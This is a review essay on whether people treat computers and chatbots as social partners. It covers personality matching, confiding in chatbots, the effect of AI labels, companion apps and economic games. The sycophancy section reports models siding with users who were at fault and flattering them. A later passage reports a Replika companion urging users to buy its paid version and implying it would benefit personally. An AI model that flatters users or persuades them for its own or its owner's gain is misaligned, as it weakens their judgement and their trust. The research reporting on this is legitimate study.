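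Johnson and Gardner had predicted the opposite, but they still counted the result as support for the media equation. They explained it by the black sheep effect, in which people sometimes turn against a member who makes their group look bad. On this reading, the students rejected the computer because they saw it as one of the team. But if both favouring and rejecting a computer teammate count as social treatment, the experiment could hardly have counted against the theory. The finding comes from about nine people per condition, in a subgroup that the researchers examined after the overall comparison had failed. It is better seen as another failure, like the one at Stanford, to produce team loyalty to a computer by using a label.

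This follow-up did not test the stronger Stanford result, the effect of a shared evaluation, which still needs a direct replication. A replication that included human partners might find the same pattern as Lee and Nass (1998), which Johnson and Gardner cite. In that study, people showed group loyalties whether they thought their partners were computers or people, but the loyalties were stronger when they thought their partners were people.

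### Men's and women's voices

Nass, Moon and Green (1997) tested whether people apply gender stereotypes to a computer whose only sign of gender is its voice. Participants rated a computer with a male voice as the better teacher of technical subjects and preferred a female voice for more personal ones. Both men and women showed this pattern.

The result is striking because people can show the effect without believing that a computer has a sex. But it is weaker evidence of social treatment than it first appears, because voices carry associations of their own. A listener may find a man's voice more convincing on engineering even in a recorded lecture or museum guide, and could respond the same way to a computer without treating it as a social partner. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare a machine that seems to be speaking for itself with one that merely plays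 back a recording, using the same voices and words for both.

Stereotypes may also have changed since 1997, so a failed replication would be particularly hard to interpret. It could mean that people no longer apply social categories to machines, or that they no longer hold this stereotype about people. An experiment today would also have to measure what participants think of male and female human teachers. A speaking language model would make such an experiment easy to run, since it can deliver the same lessons in any voice.

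### Partners with a similar personality

People tend to get on with those who resemble them. Moon and Nass (1996) found that people were also more attracted to a computer when the style of its text, dominant or submissive, matched their own personality. Nass and Lee (2001) reported a similar effect with synthesised speech, so personality matching is one of the few Stanford findings with an early conceptual replication, though by the same research group. Jin and Eastin (2023) found that extroverts had a better time with a scripted shopping chatbot when it answered quickly and wrote like an extrovert.

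*Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to open conversation with language models. In each of three experiments, 100 people who knew they were talking to an artificial system chatted with two versions of a model, called Pat and Alex. They then rated each version on six statements, such as "I felt that we are similar" and "I would chat with them again". The average rating could range from −2 to +2.

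The first experiment had 89 participants after exclusions. One version of GPT-4 wrote like an anxious person and the other like a calm one. Most people preferred the calm version, which had an average rating of 0.61, against −0.20 for the anxious one. But more anxious people tended to rate the anxious version higher, with a correlation of 0.30. Participants' anxiety was not clearly related to how they rated the calm version.

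The second experiment repeated this with an extroverted and an introverted version of the model, and the analysis included 97 people. Extroverts felt closer to the extroverted model (a correlation of 0.28), but introverts did not feel closer to the introverted one. Castiello and colleagues suggest that calm and introversion are hard to convey in a short chat. This is plausible, since an introvert who has to keep a conversation going for twenty turns may not seem very introverted.

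The researchers preregistered their third experiment, publishing their plan in advance. Participants completed a questionnaire on five broad personality traits. One version of GPT-4.1 then imitated the participant's own profile, while another imitated the exact reverse. People felt 0.57 standard deviations closer to the version that matched them, and 64 per cent preferred it.

Participants may have preferred the matching version because it was nicer, not because it was similar to them. Most people describe themselves as fairly agreeable and emotionally stable, so reversing their profile tends to produce a disagreeable and nervous one. In the study's own analysis of tone, the matching version sent far more positive messages than the reversed one, a difference of a full standard deviation, and fewer negative ones. Highly agreeable participants also had the strongest preference for their match.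 A better comparison would give each person one model with their own profile and another with a different participant's profile, so that the two versions would be equally pleasant on average.

The first two experiments largely avoid this problem because everyone met the same two characters, and the experiments compared who liked which one. Their effects were similar in size when converted to the same scale (d of 0.57 and 0.44), though in each experiment the link with personality was clear for only one character. Together, the three experiments reasonably support the claim that people like a language model more when it resembles them, even if part of the preference in the third came from the matching model's pleasantness.

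The instructions also encouraged people to respond socially. In the first two experiments, the researchers told participants that they were testing whether the participants would get along with the AI if it were a real person, and the third experiment otherwise followed the same procedure. Participants who said they felt close to Pat may have been answering that hypothetical question. The tone of their messages is better evidence, because they were not asked to adjust it. In the third experiment, they sent more positive and fewer negative messages to the matching model. But they may have been responding to the model's cheerfulness here too, since people tended to echo the tone of the messages they received. OneReach.ai, a company that sells conversational AI, helped fund the work and employed one of the researchers as an adviser, though it had no role in the design or analysis.

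### Sycophantic language models

In 1997, a computer flattered people by praising the questions they had typed into a game. Language models tend to agree with their users too much or flatter them, and this tendency, known as sycophancy, has more serious consequences. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common sycophancy is and how it affects people. They focused on models that endorse the user's behaviour, for instance by reassuring someone who has treated a friend badly.

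The researchers first tested eleven leading models, which endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault. When the forum had judged the writer to be at fault, the models still sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people then compared sycophantic replies with replies that disapproved of what the person had done. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the forum and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a model over eight turns. Afterwards they rated how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table gives the difference sycophancy made to these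 ratings, on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Other feature that varied | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, 804 people | Human-like or machine-like style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, 801 people | Reply labelled as from a person or an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict in a live chat, 800 people | None | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, as one would expect, since they already had firm opinions and knew much more than a short description contains. A change of one point on a seven-point scale is still substantial after a single conversation. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had received the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received the sycophantic one.

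People rated replies from the adviser that agreed with them as 9 to 15 per cent better, trusted its competence and integrity more, and were about 13 per cent more inclined to return to it with similar problems. A company that trains its models to please users in the short term may therefore unintentionally make those models more sycophantic.

These experiments cannot show how much of the gap comes from the flattery. They had no neutral group, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The gap may have arisen because sycophantic replies made people surer of themselves or because critical ones made them doubt themselves.

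Expressing the same judgement in a warm, informal style with human-like emotion, rather than a neutral, machine-like one, made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Style slightly changed the effect of sycophancy on trust in the adviser's integrity, but had no other significant effect on how people rated the adviser.

When the researchers labelled a reply as written by a person, participants rated it as better, trusted its author more and were more inclined to come back. The label did not significantly change how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, nor did it significantly change the effect of sycophancy on either. People thought less of advice labelled as AI but were still influenced by it, so it would be wrong to say that they discounted sycophancy once they knew it came from a machine. A modest influence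 of the label remains possible, because the reported margins of error suggest that the experiment could have missed a change of about half a point in the effect on feeling right.

### Flattery or welcome advice

Cheng and colleagues' second experiment varied both the cue and the label, as a full test of "media equal real life" requires. Agreement attributed to an AI had about as much effect on participants' sense of being in the right as agreement attributed to a person. The media equation predicts this result, but so does the explanation that participants found the reasoning persuasive and did not care who had written it.

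The second explanation fits the rest of the evidence better. If people were responding to an adviser's kindness, a warm reply should have moved them more than a cold one, but it did not. Sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so people who read them had fewer reasons to change their minds. A magazine column that left out that point of view might have had a similar effect.

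Participants who saw the adviser as more objective were also more strongly affected by its agreement. Many described the sycophantic model as "fair" or "honest", although it was only agreeing with them. They seem to have valued the reply because they thought it was impartial, whereas flattery from a friend pleases us partly because the friend is on our side. This evidence is only correlational, and being told they were right may instead have led participants to see the adviser as objective.

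Fogg and Nass told their players that the praise was unrelated to their work, so believing it would make no sense, but Cheng and colleagues' participants had no such warning. They knew, or thought they knew, whether a person or an AI had judged them, but either could in principle have given a sound opinion. A person who knows that advice came from a machine can therefore reasonably still take it seriously.

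The higher ratings for trust and for wanting to return are harder to classify. People may enjoy an adviser who approves of them, or they may think an adviser who reached what they see as the right answer is worth consulting again. The human label raised these ratings whether or not the reply was sycophantic, so they seem to depend partly on whether people think the adviser is human.

An experiment could separate the explanations by giving some participants the kind of warning that Fogg and Nass used. Before the conversation, researchers would tell them that the model sides with nearly everyone, whatever they have done, and check afterwards that they believed it. If the effect on their judgement persisted, it would be closer to a social response to flattery. If it disappeared, they had been relying on the advice, and warning users about a model's tendency to agree, or training it to agree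 less, would protect them much better than reminding them that it is an AI.

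## Confiding in a machine and feeling close to it

Telling a chatbot something private is a bigger step than taking its advice, which a person can do without feeling anything for it. Psychologists call this self-disclosure, which is different from AI disclosure, the practice of telling people that their partner is artificial. Self-disclosure between people tends to be reciprocal. One person reveals something, the other reveals something similarly private, and after a few rounds they feel closer. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection* uses a model of intimacy in which the listener's response produces the closeness by making the speaker feel understood, validated and cared for. A computer can easily reveal something in return, but making someone feel cared for may be harder if they know it is a computer.

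### A computer that confides first

Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, tested whether people would confide in a computer that first confided in them. A computer asked participants personal questions, and for some of them it introduced each question with a fact about itself. Themistocleous, Pagiaslis and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure decisions*, quote one of these introductions. The computer said that it could run at up to 266 megahertz, but that 90 per cent of users had no use for such speeds, so it rarely got used to its full potential. Then it asked, "What has been your biggest disappointment in life?" People who received these introductions disclosed more than those who received only the questions. They also disclosed more when the easy questions came before the intimate ones. In a second experiment, Moon found that an intimate exchange with a computer could affect how people behaved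 in later interactions.

The computer disclosed only ordinary facts about itself as a machine, so participants didn't have to imagine that it had a human life. But they may have confided in it for reasons other than reciprocity. A remark about unused potential suggests what kind of disappointment to write about, and any introduction makes a blunt question less abrupt. Themistocleous and colleagues describe a later experiment by Zimmer and colleagues (2010) that compared different introductions. For example, a question about the participant's last visit to a doctor followed a statement that people should see one every year. Introductions like this, which gave a reason for the question, drew more disclosure than unrelated statements did.

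Themistocleous and colleagues then tested 27 versions of an online questionnaire that asked 1,276 people about topics such as drug use and sexual preferences. Explaining the purpose of a question again increased disclosure. Such an explanation reveals nothing private about the asker, so some of Moon's effect could come from putting the question in context. Their results also supported Moon on the order of questions, although Acquisti and colleagues (2012) had found that people disclosed more when the most intrusive questions came first.

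Chatbots can confide things that sound much more human than a remark about processor speed. In *Dialoging Resonance* (2021), users revealed more about themselves as a chatbot that recommended films revealed more about itself. They did so more when the conversation was about COVID-19 than when it was about films, perhaps because the pandemic had given them more to confide. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) reviews other experiments in which a chatbot's self-disclosure led users to disclose more or made them more satisfied, but only if the disclosure was relevant and seemed appropriate. Reciprocity has therefore held up in several conceptual replications, which makes it one of the better supported Stanford findings.

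People can also feel less close to a machine when it confides too much. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) had 193 students go through a short scripted session with an AI counsellor that looked either human or machine-like. The counsellor said nothing about itself, mentioned some experiences, or described deep emotions. Students felt closest to the machine-like counsellor when it disclosed a little, and less close when it disclosed a lot. With the human-looking counsellor, ratings generally rose as it disclosed more. Each condition had only about 32 students and the researchers had not predicted the shape of this pattern, so the study needs repeating. The pattern fits earlier research they review, in which people readily accept that a machine can plan and act but find it unsettling when one seems to have feelings.

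### Why knowing could make people more open or less

A person who confides in a machine need not worry about being judged. *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being* cites an experiment by Lucas and colleagues in which people were more willing to share personal information with an agent operated by a machine than with one operated by a human. The article also mentions employees who preferred to discuss stress and anxiety with an AI counsellor.

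Such results count against the idea that people treat machines as confidants. If people speak more freely because they think nobody is judging them, they are treating the machine more like a diary than applying the rules they use with other people. Moon's result is better evidence for CASA because her participants all knew they were typing to a computer and still disclosed more when it gave them information about itself.

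Knowing that a partner is a machine can also make people less open. Sympathy is welcome partly because it shows that someone cares, and a person who thinks that a machine cannot care may find its kind words empty. Labeling a partner as an AI could therefore lead people to share more secrets but feel less close to it. Which effect is stronger should depend on the subject. People have good reason to prefer a machine when a question is embarrassing, but they have little to fear from either partner when discussing career plans. Most of the label comparisons below used fairly safe subjects, so they were more likely to show a drawback to the AI label than a benefit.

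### The same conversation under two labels

Early evidence suggested that people benefit from confiding in a partner whether they think it is a person or a chatbot. Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) had people talk about their feelings or about facts with a partner they believed was one or the other. Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* that existing theory did not clearly predict which partner would help people more. According to *Replika in the Metaverse*, the 98 participants got as many emotional, relational and psychological benefits from disclosing to a supposed chatbot as to a supposed person. The benefits came from talking about feelings rather than only facts.

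With about 49 people per label, however, the experiment was too small to establish that the benefits were equal. The margin of error on a difference between the labels would have been roughly 0.4 standard deviations. If the chatbot label reduced the benefit by a quarter of a standard deviation, an experiment this size would detect it only about one time in five.

A more recent, even smaller experiment did find a difference. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports that Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues had 22 adults answer questions about their health, work, social life and goals from two chatbots with the same script, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant. People wrote more to Sam, found the conversation more comforting and thought Sam more capable of feeling. But they rated D12 as slightly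 friendlier and used more emotional language with it, and they trusted the two about equally.

Most participants suspected that Sam was a chatbot too. Laban concluded that the introduction had an effect even though people knew it was false. If he is right, this was a cue comparison, in which a human name and job title made people more forthcoming with a machine. But someone who only suspects that Sam is a chatbot, and thinks there is a one in four chance that a research assistant will read her answers, has a good reason to write fuller ones. With so few people and so many measures, some of the differences may also be due to chance.

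Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, provide much better evidence. They varied both who had written the partner's words and who participants thought had written them. Their 492 students in Germany spent about fifteen minutes on a text version of the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers answer the same series of questions and read each other's answers. The researchers had collected all the partners' answers in advance, so no partner was present. Six people had written some of the answers in a laboratory, and PaLM 2, a Google language model, had generated the rest after being asked to invent six students and answer as them. At the end, participants rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles that overlapped to different degrees.

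In the first study, all participants believed that their partner was human. After personal questions, such as one about their most treasured memory, those who read the AI's answers felt closer to their partner than those who read human answers (averages of 4.48 and 3.85, a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations). After small talk, there was no clear difference. The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people. Participants tended to feel closer to partners who used more of these words, and also used slightly more of them in their own answers, as reciprocity predicts.

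This does not mean that language models are better than people at making friends, because the human writers had instructions to answer each question within 90 seconds and nobody had asked them to win the reader over. They also had real memories they might want to keep private, while the model could make up a touching one without revealing anything.

The second study used only the personal questions and told some participants that their partner was an AI. Average closeness was 4.17 with the human label and 3.72 with the AI label, a difference of 0.24 standard deviations. People wrote less when they thought they were writing to an AI, 182 words compared with 198, but the proportion of personal words was nearly the same. Fear of judgement does not seem to have held people back when they thought their partner was human.

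The article's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", but "only" is too strong. The published averages imply that, under the AI label, people felt about equally close to their partner (roughly 3.7) whether an AI or a human had written the words, so the AI's 0.63-point advantage under the human label almost disappeared. However, the difference between the two advantages was not statistically significant. A real difference would count against the media equation, which predicts that a more open partner gains as much closeness under either label.

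The label may already have had some effect by the time participants first rated their closeness, when they knew only their partner's name, age, home town and subject. Closeness then rose by 1.21 points with the human label and by 1.03 with the AI label. Subtracting these gains from the final ratings gives starting ratings of about 2.96 and 2.69.

More than half of the final gap of 0.45 points therefore existed before the personal questions began. The remaining 0.18 arose during the conversation and could easily be due to chance. The AI label seems to have made people feel less close to their partner at the start, but the conversation then brought them closer almost as much as it did under the human label. Kleinert and colleagues based their main comparison only on the final ratings because the label had already influenced the first ones. That is the right way to measure the label's total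 effect, but it doesn't show how much people still responded to the conversation itself.

Some of the gain may not come from confiding, since small talk also made people feel closer. The AI label also made the exchange odd, because people who believed it were reading the treasured memories of a student they knew did not exist. A chatbot that spoke as itself would have less to confide, but it would not be inventing memories.

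### Sympathy from a person or a machine

Fast Friends partners took turns talking about themselves. The reply people get after confiding should matter more for feeling cared for, and other experiments have tested its effect. Rubin and colleagues (2025) asked 725 people to describe a recent emotional experience. The researchers told some that another participant would reply and others that an AI would. After a minute, everyone received a reply from a language model. People who thought a person had written it found it more empathic, by 0.34 standard deviations.

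Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated this for a university class with a newer model and found a difference of 0.47. The average ratings in her statistical output were 9.2 out of 10 with the human label and 8.5 with the AI label, though her text gives somewhat lower figures for both. She recruited 348 people and analysed 272. Most of those she excluded (66) had failed an attention check. Her estimate has a margin of error from about 0.2 to 0.7 and agrees well with the original. The study is nearly a direct replication, because she followed the original procedure closely apart from the newer model and an extra check on what participants wrote.

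Zhao also looked separately at three aspects of empathy: understanding someone's feelings, sharing them, and caring enough to want to help. The label clearly affected ratings of sharing and caring, but the difference for understanding was smaller and not statistically significant. Rubin and colleagues had seen the same pattern in another of their experiments. If this pattern is real, people accept that a machine may have understood what they said but reasonably doubt that it feels anything about it, rather than simply marking down anything that comes from an AI.

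The label can also change which replies people prefer. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) studied whether people feel heard when they describe an emotional situation. Kleinert and colleagues report that people in the study rated AI replies above human ones until they realised that the replies came from an AI, and then rated the human ones higher. The wording was the same, so learning the source lowered the ratings by more than any advantage in the AI's wording had raised them.

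These are the effects of the label on the main measures, each expressed as the advantage of the human label:

| Experiment | Measure | Human label | AI label | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinert and colleagues | Closeness, nine pictures | 4.17 | 3.72 | 0.24 |
| Kleinert and colleagues | Length of participants' answers, in words | 198 | 182 | 0.25 |
| Rubin and colleagues | Empathy of the reply | not given here | not given here | 0.34 |
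| Zhao | Empathy of the reply, out of 10 | 9.2 | 8.5 | 0.47 |
| Zhao | Shared warmth and trust, out of 100 | 77.6 | 69.7 | 0.37 |

In brief text exchanges, the AI label lowers scores by roughly a quarter to a half of a standard deviation. With a difference of 0.24, a randomly chosen person from the human-label group would feel closer to their partner than a randomly chosen person from the AI-label group about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the label had no effect. People who know their partner is a machine still grow closer to it during the conversation, reveal personal things at much the same rate, and rate its sympathy highly, but they put in slightly less effort and feel somewhat less cared for.

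### Months with a companion chatbot

Fifteen minutes with a stranger is a poor guide to a relationship that lasts months. Users of companion apps such as Replika, which offers an artificial friend or partner, chose the app knowing that the companion was artificial. *Replika in the Metaverse* describes a study by Skjuve and colleagues of 18 Replika users. Their relationships with it began superficially, but as their trust grew, they told it more and became emotionally involved. They valued it for being accepting, understanding and non-judgemental. In another small study, of 14 existing users, Xie and Pentina concluded that such chatbots might help with mental health but could also be addictive and damage intimate relationships with people.

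These studies show that people can become attached to a chatbot while knowing it is a machine. They cannot show how often this happens, because people who found their companion unsatisfying would mostly have stopped using it before researchers recruited users to study. A user who is deeply attached to a chatbot might also have felt even closer to a person who wrote the same messages.

A companion may appeal to people partly because it is a machine. In the laboratory, people's lower fear of judgement and their sense that a machine's warmth is empty have opposite effects, but the Replika users seem to have felt the lack of judgement as a kind of warmth. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Technological folie à deux* that a chatbot will not reject its user and has no needs of its own to negotiate, and they suggest that socially anxious people may come to prefer it to human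 company for these reasons. Such users already rely on their companion not being a person, so they would learn nothing new from the reminders of this that some laws now require.

Dohnány and colleagues cite two more recent studies, from OpenAI and MIT, in which heavy chatbot use was associated with more loneliness, social isolation and emotional dependence. The most isolated participants accounted for these results. The heaviest ChatGPT users were also more likely to regard it as a friend. Zhao mentions an earlier survey of users of Character.AI, a service for talking to artificial characters, in which she and her colleagues found that using it as a companion was associated with lower well-being, even though users said it gave them emotional support.

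It is hard to tell from such links what causes what. Lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot for hours, but spending hours with a chatbot also leaves less time for friends, and both could be true of the same person. People can also depend on a service they feel nothing for, so dependence doesn't imply closeness. The finding about isolated users does suggest that averages across all users may hide a small group whose attachment is strong and possibly harmful.

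It remains unclear whether the AI label reduces closeness more or less as months pass. If it mostly makes first impressions less warm, as the ratings in Kleinert and colleagues' study suggest, its effect may fade as users build up a history with their companion. But the effect could also grow as they notice that the companion's stories about itself are invented or that it never needs anything from them. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to write regularly to a chatbot or a human pen friend and measure closeness every few weeks. They would have to tell everyone which partner they had, since they could hardly deceive people for months. The experiment would show whether the gap in closeness between the two groups narrows with time, but it would not isolate the effect of the label, because the two partners would also write different things.

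## Fairness, generosity and guilt towards machines

Most of the social responses described so far require no sacrifice. Rating a computer kindly takes no more effort than rating it harshly, and confiding in a chatbot may even make someone feel better. In economic games, by contrast, players earn real money, usually a few pounds or dollars, and can be generous only by giving some of it up. When the other player is a machine, that sacrifice often benefits nobody. Many players then keep their money, whereas people who apply social rules to machines automatically should still be generous. These games provide some of the clearest evidence that knowing a partner is a machine changes what people do.

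### Four games with money at stake

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum, say £10, and decides how much of it to give to another player, who has no say. A purely selfish player gives nothing. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, and then neither player gets anything. If she accepts an offer of £2, she gets £2 and the proposer keeps £8. Many people refuse such offers, giving up the £2 to punish the proposer for being unfair.

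The trust game tests whether people repay trust. In one version, the first player can either end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then take 100 points and leave the first with nothing, or give both players 70.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, each gets 5 points if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 8 and the cooperator gets 1. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does (8 instead of 5, or 3 instead of 1), but two cooperators each earn more than two defectors.

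Strangers usually play these games once and anonymously, so nobody can build a reputation or take revenge later. But a choice that looks kind can still be selfish, since the first player in the trust game may hand over the decision only because she expects to get 70 points back. The dictator and the second player in the trust game have nothing to gain from being kind, so their choices are the best measure of generosity.

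### Exploiting a cooperative machine

In an early and much-cited experiment, Sanfey and colleagues (2003) found that people refused unfair offers in the ultimatum game less often when the offers came from a computer than when they came from a person. This makes sense if people refuse in order to punish greed, since a computer does not suffer from losing money. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2016) had people play bargaining games against opponents they believed were humans or computers, and concluded that people don't feel guilty about exploiting machines.

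People might also cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to be selfish. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Algorithm exploitation* by asking American players what they expected their partner to do. The researchers told some players that their partner was another person and others that it was an AI being developed to reason much as people do. The AI cooperated exactly as often as people had in the same game.

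Players expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person, but cooperated with it less. In the trust game above, 75 per cent of second players repaid a person's trust, and 34 per cent repaid the AI's. These players already knew their partner had cooperated, so mistrust cannot explain the difference. In the prisoner's dilemma, 49 per cent cooperated with a person and 36 per cent with the AI. Results were similar in Chicken, a game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both sides.

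The trust result is by far the strongest. The differences in the other two games were statistically significant only because the researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in the predicted direction. With two-tailed tests, both p-values would have been just above the usual threshold for significance.

The researchers also tested whether people simply enjoy beating machines. In a game called Stag Hunt, a player who defects against a cooperative partner finishes ahead of that partner but earns less than she would by cooperating. People cooperated with the AI nearly as often as with a person (80 per cent compared with 86). When people did exploit the AI, they seem to have done so for money rather than for the pleasure of winning.

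After the games, the American players rated their guilt from 0 to 6. Those who had exploited a person averaged 1.5, and those who had exploited the AI averaged 0.7. Both averages were low, but the comparison probably understates the difference. Only a quarter of second players in the trust game exploited a person, and those who would have felt very guilty about it presumably held back. Two thirds exploited the AI, so that group should have included many more people prone to guilt.

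In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) reran the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. In the trust game, 66 per cent of second players repaid a person and 56 per cent repaid the AI. In the prisoner's dilemma, participants cooperated about equally often with both. They also felt about as guilty after exploiting the AI as after exploiting a person, with an average guilt rating of 2.5 for the AI.

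The article's claim that the exploitation of machines is absent in Japan is stronger than the data support. The researchers calculated that the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one it found. The evidence is better that Japanese players exploited the AI less than American players did, although this was clear only in the trust game. The researchers suggest that Japanese players may be more inclined to believe that machines have feelings, more worried about their own reputation, or more likely to have imagined a person who would gain from the AI's success.

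### Who gets the machine's money

In these experiments, nobody received the points that the AI earned, and the instructions did not suggest that anyone would. Being generous to the AI therefore meant something different from being generous to a person.

A study that records a choice as "cooperation" regardless of who gets the money is grouping different acts together. In the American version of the trust game, each point was worth two cents, so a second player who settles for 70 points instead of 100 gives up 60 cents. If her partner is a person, that person receives $1.40 as a result. If her partner is an AI whose points go to nobody, the researchers pay out less. If a company collected the AI's winnings, the company would receive the $1.40.

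"Exploitation" is therefore an odd word for keeping 60 cents when giving it up would benefit no one. It is more surprising that a third of the American players gave it up. One explanation, from CASA, is that they were following the rule that favors should be returned. But some may have assumed that the money went to someone, and others may have preferred the outcome with the highest point total, 140 instead of 100.

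In *Do As I Say, Not As I Do*, de Melo and his colleagues distinguished computers that play for themselves from agents that play on behalf of people. Few other studies made clear who received the machine's earnings. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, read the instructions of 160 experiments on cooperation with machines and found that participants in 132 of them learned nothing about what happened to those earnings. Participants in another 14 read that the machine kept the earnings, and those in five read that nobody received them. Only nine experiments named a human beneficiary, either the programmer or an uninvolved participant.

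They then ran an experiment with 899 American decision makers to find out how much this matters. Some played a dictator game, and others played a game in which their partner had already made a kind or unkind move. In each round they chose between two ways of dividing money, one better for them and the other more generous. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one kind of partner.

| Partner | Who received the partner's money | Generous choices |
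|---|---|---|
| Person | That person | 29.9% |
| Machine | An uninvolved participant | 24.3% |
| Machine | The programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine | Participants were not told | 14.5% |
| Machine | The machine | 13.4% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% |

The gap in generosity between people and machines was about 21 percentage points when the machine earned money for nobody, but only about six points when it earned money for another participant. By this measure, roughly three quarters of the apparent lack of generosity towards machines arose because no person would benefit.

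The remaining six points are more interesting for CASA, because the money reached a stranger either way. Putting a machine between two people made one slightly less generous to the other. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that the machine may make the recipient seem more distant.

The bottom two rows differ by four points, although money that "remains with the machine" and money that nobody earns are financially the same, since the researchers pay out neither. If the difference is real, it may be the closest thing in this experiment to generosity towards the machine itself. But much of what looked like generosity to a machine may have been a preference for larger totals. When no person stood to gain and the generous option did not increase the total payout, only 3 to 5 per cent chose it, and the researchers attributed most of these choices to confusion or to concern about what the experimenter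 would think.

Participants who were not told what happened to the machine's earnings behaved much like those who knew that the machine kept them. Afterwards, 42 per cent of the uninformed participants said they thought nobody received the money, compared with 18 per cent of people who read the same instructions but did not play. The players may have persuaded themselves that nobody would lose out, since this made it easier to keep the money. An experiment that does not say who receives the money therefore measures both how people treat machines and what they find it convenient to believe about them.

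In ordinary life, money paid for a chatbot usually goes to a company, so a user who pays out of affection for a companion is giving to its owner, whether or not she thinks of it that way. Von Schenk and colleagues asked a newly created Replika companion whether they should buy the paid version. It encouraged them to buy it and indicated that the companion would benefit personally. When asked the same question about its own paid version, ChatGPT gave no direct recommendation and made clear that the payment would not benefit the chatbot, but it did not mention that OpenAI would benefit.

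### When ChatGPT decides for another person

An experiment can remove most of this ambiguity by letting a language model make the decisions while a real person receives the money. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment with 2,905 people in an online sample broadly typical of the United Kingdom. In some groups, the version of ChatGPT available in January 2023 made a randomly chosen half of one player's decisions. In others, that player could choose whether to delegate decisions to it. Both players knew their earnings depended on the result.

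The participants played five games, including the ultimatum game, the prisoner's dilemma and a version of Stag Hunt. In the fourth, a trust game, the first player could send 2 points, which the researchers tripled to 6, and the second player could return any number of the 6. In the fifth, both players picked one of five planets and earned more if they picked the same one. When the rules made ChatGPT's involvement visible, participants gave two answers for each situation, one to apply if the other person had made the decision and one if ChatGPT had. The last column below gives the effect sizes, calculated from the published figures.

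| Decision | When a person decides | When ChatGPT decides | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the other player | 74% | 62% | 0.26 |
| Points returned after being trusted, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 | 0.14 |
| Cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% | 0.14 |
| Cooperate in Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% | 0.14 |
| Pick the most popular planet (Earth) | 69% | 60% | 0.19 |
| Offer in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 | 0.20 |
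| Lowest offer accepted, out of 10 | 4.12 | 4.17 | 0.03 |

Fairness, trust, trustworthiness, cooperation and coordination all fell, but only slightly. Even when ChatGPT was deciding, people offered nearly half of the money in the ultimatum game, and about half of them cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. The lowest offer they would accept hardly changed, and the small difference was in the opposite direction to the one Sanfey and colleagues had found. In this experiment a person would have kept the rest of the money, so refusing an unfair offer still cost someone money.

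Much of the drop probably reflects what people expected ChatGPT to do. The planet game shows this best, because kindness has no role in it. Both players want to match, so someone who switches away from Earth must think that ChatGPT is less likely to pick it. That expectation was correct, as ChatGPT rarely picked the popular choice. Participants also rated AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than people, which gave them a reason to trust it less and to avoid the risk of cooperating in Stag Hunt. They were wrong about Stag Hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, where ChatGPT always cooperated.

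Second players in the trust game may have returned less because they were applying the ordinary social rule for repaying trust. Expectations cannot explain the lower returns, since nothing more could happen to these players. When ChatGPT decides to trust you, the person who receives the money you return has not done you a favour, so on a strict reading of the rule you owe that person less than you would owe someone who had taken the risk herself. A lower repayment therefore need not mean that people treat a machine's partner with contempt.

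The design may also have exaggerated the differences. Asking someone what she would do with a person and then with ChatGPT implies that the answers should differ. But von Schenk and colleagues gave each participant only one partner and still found somewhat less generosity through a machine, so the side-by-side questions are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Nearly half of the participants had used ChatGPT before, and their reactions to it were no milder than those of participants who had not. Letting people adapt ChatGPT to their own preferences, for example by choosing between fairness and efficiency, also made no difference to how others treated it. Other participants doubted that a few such choices could make the model represent a person adequately.

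### Partners who might be machines

In some of Dvorak and colleagues' groups, participants could secretly delegate to ChatGPT. Their partners, who knew this was possible but not whether it had happened, behaved as they did with people. They scored 0.71 on an index from 0 to 1 that combined all the decisions. Participants who knew which they were facing scored 0.69 with a person and 0.65 with ChatGPT.

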